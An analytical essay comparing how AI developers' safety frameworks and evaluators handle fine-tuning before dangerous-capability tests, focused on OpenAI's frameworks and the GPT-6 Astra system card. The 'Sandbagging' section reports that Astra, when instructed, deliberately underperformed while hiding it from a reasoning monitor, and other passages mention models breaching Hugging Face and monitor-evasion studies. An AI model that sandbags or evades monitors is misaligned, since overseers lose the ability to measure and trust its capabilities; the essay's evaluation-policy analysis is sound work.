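*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible than the old one. It criticizes the sections on safeguards for not saying how confident OpenAI must be that they work, and says this makes the framework a weak commitment. The framework's passage on elicitation has a similar weakness, because it names the attacker as the standard but an outsider cannot tell from it how much fine-tuning would be enough.

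### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again, after its models broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, writes that most of the framework dates from December 2023, but OpenAI rewrote the passage on fine-tuning in 2025.

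The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI will bring back the 2023 promise.

OpenAI appears to have released Astra before finishing the revision of its framework. When it confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, it linked to the April 2025 version, which said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable. OpenAI's November 2026 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is organised around containing models during research, monitoring their internal use and protecting against misuse after release.

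### What other frameworks require

OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements. It serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law on frontier AI and as the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice. In describing how it assesses risk, OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" but does not mention fine-tuning. The full EU framework may contain more.

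OpenAI repeats there its view that elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but adds that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold. It partly reconciles these claims by using safety margins and by treating a model as over a threshold if OpenAI cannot show otherwise. A margin would be enough if it exceeded the gain an attacker could get from fine-tuning, but OpenAI doesn't estimate that gain.

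Companies that sign the European code, published in July 2025, agree to use up-to-date elicitation methods that reduce the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. The code lists fine-tuning as an example. Testers must at least match the elicitation that realistic misusers could carry out. This suggests training an open-weight model on related tasks if a skilled attacker could do the same. A company could reasonably argue that the rule doesn't call for such training when the model is closed and nobody outside can retrain it.

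Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, placed a model in a higher danger level if the model had certain abilities or could gain them through further training that cost less than 1% of the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit was $1 million. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% of the original training, so the policy covered most of what an attacker might do. It also set a budget for testers, which neither of OpenAI's frameworks does.

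The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework described the test in more detail. Testers had to at least train the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. This minimum was therefore the third level, general training in tool use and agency. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, scaffolds and expert prompting, but Anthropic could estimate the effect of further fine-tuning instead of carrying it out.

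In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. This rule set when to test, and "progress" referred to the company's own improvements to its models. In the February 2025 version, the company asks testers to equip a model with suitable scaffolding and "other augmentations". That phrase could include fine-tuning on related tasks but does not require it.

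The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary, so it does not require developers to reach a particular level.

| Framework | Preparation it calls for | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Versions fine-tuned for each route to misuse | 4, for every model covered |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Almost no refusals and the best scaffolds; fine-tuning if the weights will be released | 2 for closed models; fine-tuning of an unstated kind for open ones |
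| OpenAI's governance framework, 2026 | State-of-the-art evaluations | None stated |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Count abilities reachable with training that costs under 1% of the original | In effect 4, within that budget |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Train for instructions, tools and fewer refusals; consider attackers' fine-tuning | 3 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Scaffolding and other augmentations | None stated |
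| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Match what realistic misusers could elicit | Depends on the misuser, up to 4 |
| NIST draft, January 2025 | Voluntary guidance | None |

### What evaluators did from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, before OpenAI had a safety framework, ARC Evals tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves to new computers and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at this. In the system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI cautioned that the tested versions had no task-specific fine-tuning, which could change the result. Nine months later, OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

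Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that as early as 2022 people expected these tests to include fine-tuning, but that it did not become the norm. Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, is one of the few known examples of such fine-tuning with a closed model.

In early 2025, Steven Adler reviewed what the leading companies had promised and reported. He concluded that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions of its models, and he found little evidence that it was doing so.

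In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days for some safety tests that had previously taken months. It also reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned an older, less capable model for these tests but had never published scores for fine-tuned versions of newer models such as o1 and o3-mini. The newer models were reasoning models, so results from the older one may have been a poor guide to how much they would gain from fine-tuning.

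OpenAI replied that automation had shortened its tests, that there was no agreed way to do fine-tuning, and that its methods were the best it could manage. Johannes Heidecke, whose team ran the tests, said the company had struck "a good balance", as The Decoder also reported.

The point that no agreed method existed was partly right. METR had published its elicitation guidelines a year earlier but had not fully tested them. Still, OpenAI had made its promise in 2023 without waiting for one. It could have tried a simple method and described the limitations, as it did with gpt-oss in August 2025.

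A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published the narrower framework. Adler complained that the company was quietly reducing its commitments, because its list of changes did not mention that it would no longer test fine-tuned versions of every model. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since most users of a closed model cannot retrain it, but a company should disclose that it has dropped a test.

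### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the company applies the 2025 framework to its most capable models. OpenAI tested Astra with various prompts and scaffolds. It acknowledges that fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds might reveal greater abilities, but it does not report training Astra on tasks related to any of the dangerous ones.

It rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Fine-tuning could have raised the last two ratings but not the first, since Critical is the top level.

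#### Cybersecurity

OpenAI does not report giving Astra any extra training before these tests. In one test, experts asked it to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in a widely used browser. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or technical help. Astra worked in OpenAI's standard coding scaffold, with web access and up to 64 additional agents. It had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

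Irregular's results leave more room for improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An attacker with stolen weights might do better after training the model on similar targets. A better result would not change OpenAI's rating, but it might affect how much the company should spend on protecting the weights.

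OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to train Astra to reason, but does not say how many of the training tasks involved hacking. If many did, Astra had already received much of the training that an evaluator would otherwise have had to add before the test.

Some of that earlier training may have been too close to the test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model is given a known vulnerability in a browser component and must turn it into an attack. In one task, it failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given and used a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore thinks the score may be inflated. It built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators who fine-tune a model on old vulnerabilities would need a similar check.

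#### Refusals in the biology tests

To stop refusals from hiding what Astra knew, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer on the four tests for the High level. This raised Astra's score on a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge from 63.33% to 90%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign.

These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately limited answers, and 6 mistakes. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions instead. That method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Both results are above the warning level, so the choice of method did not matter in this case.

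Counting refusals as correct takes little effort, and OpenAI calls the result a conservative upper bound. But it is an upper bound only on what the model would score if it stopped refusing. A model that answers every question and gets half of them wrong scores 50%, even if a week of training would have raised its score to 80%.

Astra stayed below the warning level on one of the four tests, the error-finding test ProtocolQA. It scored 45.37%, with refusals counted as correct, against a warning level of 54%. METR had persuaded OpenAI to train gpt-oss on exercises like these. Training Astra this way would probably not have changed the decision, because OpenAI already treated the model as High based on the other three tests.

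#### Results that rest on failure

OpenAI concluded that Astra was not at the Critical level in biology because it fell short on all four current tests for that level. The tests involve predicting the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. OpenAI gave a separate score for a helpful-only version on three of the tests.

| Prediction task | Astra | Helpful-only version | Warning level |
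|---|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble properly | 0.528 | No separate score | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How bacterial viruses and their hosts evolve together (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Removing refusals made little difference, so refusals probably did not hold Astra back. Fine-tuning it on related tasks might have made more difference. Three of the scores would need a large gain to reach the warning level, but the first is much closer. In that task, the model receives 5,000 examples with their results and can write its own programs to learn from them. A version fine-tuned on this kind of analysis with other proteins might choose better methods. Astra scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on this task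 despite being far better at hacking, which suggests that general improvements in a model do not necessarily help with it.

OpenAI describes its warning levels as preliminary, and it set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It says it uses them to decide when to look more closely. A small gain from fine-tuning would therefore be a good reason to examine Astra further, but it would not prove that Astra was dangerous.

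The 2025 rule on access is harder to apply to AI self-improvement. In one test, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real problems in OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. It scored 78.05%, or about 32 of the 41. OpenAI says this is below the level that would suggest a High rating.

OpenAI's own staff are the people most likely to use Astra to speed up AI research. They have its weights, the systems to train it and many past problems to train it on. Under OpenAI's principle of matching the test to the expected access, it would be natural to test a version trained on other research problems, but the system card does not report testing one.

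#### Sandbagging

Under several positions described earlier, a developer can test a helpful-only model without further training only if it can show that the model is not sandbagging. This is harder to show for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol.

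OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. OpenAI had instructed the model to do this, so the result is evidence that Astra can sandbag covertly, not that it is inclined to. When OpenAI only mentioned that it was monitoring the model's reasoning, Astra did not hide its sandbagging. Astra also behaved better overall than its predecessor in OpenAI's other tests.

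Even so, the result strengthens the case for at least some fine-tuning. Training on a small set of good demonstrations, as in the experiments with password-locked models, would take much less work than the training OpenAI gave gpt-oss. It would also test the assumption that the biology and self-improvement ratings partly rest on.

### Current practice compared

The table compares what evaluators added to a model before testing it. "Does not report" means that the published account doesn't mention an addition, though the evaluator may have made it.

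| Evaluation | Refusals | General agent training | Related-task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 | Removed by training | Practice with web browsing, for biology | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, Astra, biology | Counted as correct, or a helpful-only version | Does not report | Does not report |
| OpenAI, Astra, cybersecurity | Does not report | Does not report | Does not report |
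| OpenAI, Astra, self-improvement | Does not report | Does not report | Does not report |
| SecureBio, Astra | Helpful-only version for some tests; outside filters off | Does not report | Does not report |
| AISI, the two Astra models on Zero Energy | Cyber safeguards off | Does not report | Does not report |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Asked again after a refusal | None | None |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Left in place | Does not report | Does not report |

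The developers of all these models gave them some agent training but rarely say how much or in what fields. The third column covers only what evaluators added.

gpt-oss is the only model in the table that evaluators are known to have trained on related tasks, and it is also an open-weight model released by a company whose framework calls for fine-tuning in that situation. The access rule explains OpenAI's conduct fairly well, then. It does not explain why government testers left GLM-5.2 as it was, when anyone could download and retrain it.

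The wording of these reports can make tests look more thorough than they were. OpenAI says it switched off its filters for SecureBio's work "to maximally elicit the model's capabilities". This was sensible, since the filters would have blocked many of the answers, but it did not train the model. A reader who saw only that phrase might assume that somebody had also tried training.

### Why practice falls short of the advice

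Evaluators may be skipping related-task training because the strongest models already exceed the thresholds without it. This is consistent with Astra's cybersecurity rating and its High rating in biology. It doesn't explain the lack of such training in the tests of Critical ability in biology or the tests of self-improvement, where OpenAI relied on Astra's failures as evidence that it was below the threshold.

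Limited access explains much of what outside evaluators do, since they mostly cannot train leading closed models and often have little time. For instance, AISI could not complete the long-task part of its study of how easily Astra could evade monitoring. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work on its premises. This gives them much closer access than before, but their task is to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

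OpenAI had the access it needed, as did AISI and CAISI when they tested open-weight models, so cost and time are more likely to have been the obstacles for them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI explains that it now releases models more often and so needs automated tests that it can run quickly. It keeps slower investigations, which it calls deep dives, for cases where its safety advisers want more evidence. These can include laboratory studies, expert testing and anything else the advisers consider useful, so fine-tuning on related tasks would easily qualify.

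OpenAI spends heavily on some tests. It ran Astra for 41 hours against a single browser, with experts watching, and it has paid for laboratory studies of whether its models help novices. A training run on related tasks might cost more than either, but the company could limit such training to the few abilities where a model's rating is in doubt. Cost therefore better explains why OpenAI doesn't fine-tune every model in every field, as it promised to in 2023, than why it doesn't do this fine-tuning at all.

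Evaluators may also think that the training would add little. The small cybersecurity gain with gpt-oss supports this view, and OpenAI could reasonably have expected the same of a newer model with even more agent training. But the company has not made that argument for Astra. It says that fine-tuning could bring out abilities its tests did not. If OpenAI has unpublished evidence that the gain would be small, publishing that evidence would answer much of Adler's criticism.

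Another, simpler reason is that hardly anyone has to fine-tune models before testing them. OpenAI's treatment of Astra departs from what it promised in 2023 and from what Adler recommends, but it is consistent with the fine-tuning clause of the 2025 framework, at least when considering only customers, who cannot retrain the model. The European code could require more where a realistic misuser can retrain a model, and it applies to open-weight models that companies offer in Europe. But a developer can decline to sign the code and show in some other way that it complies with the law.

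A modest change to the frameworks would cover the cases where fine-tuning matters most. A developer could commit to training a model on related tasks whenever the model's rating depends on a failed test and someone in the threat model, including the developer's own staff, could retrain it. For Astra, that would have meant one training project on AI research problems and perhaps a second in biology, if OpenAI took the theft of the weights seriously, but none in cybersecurity.
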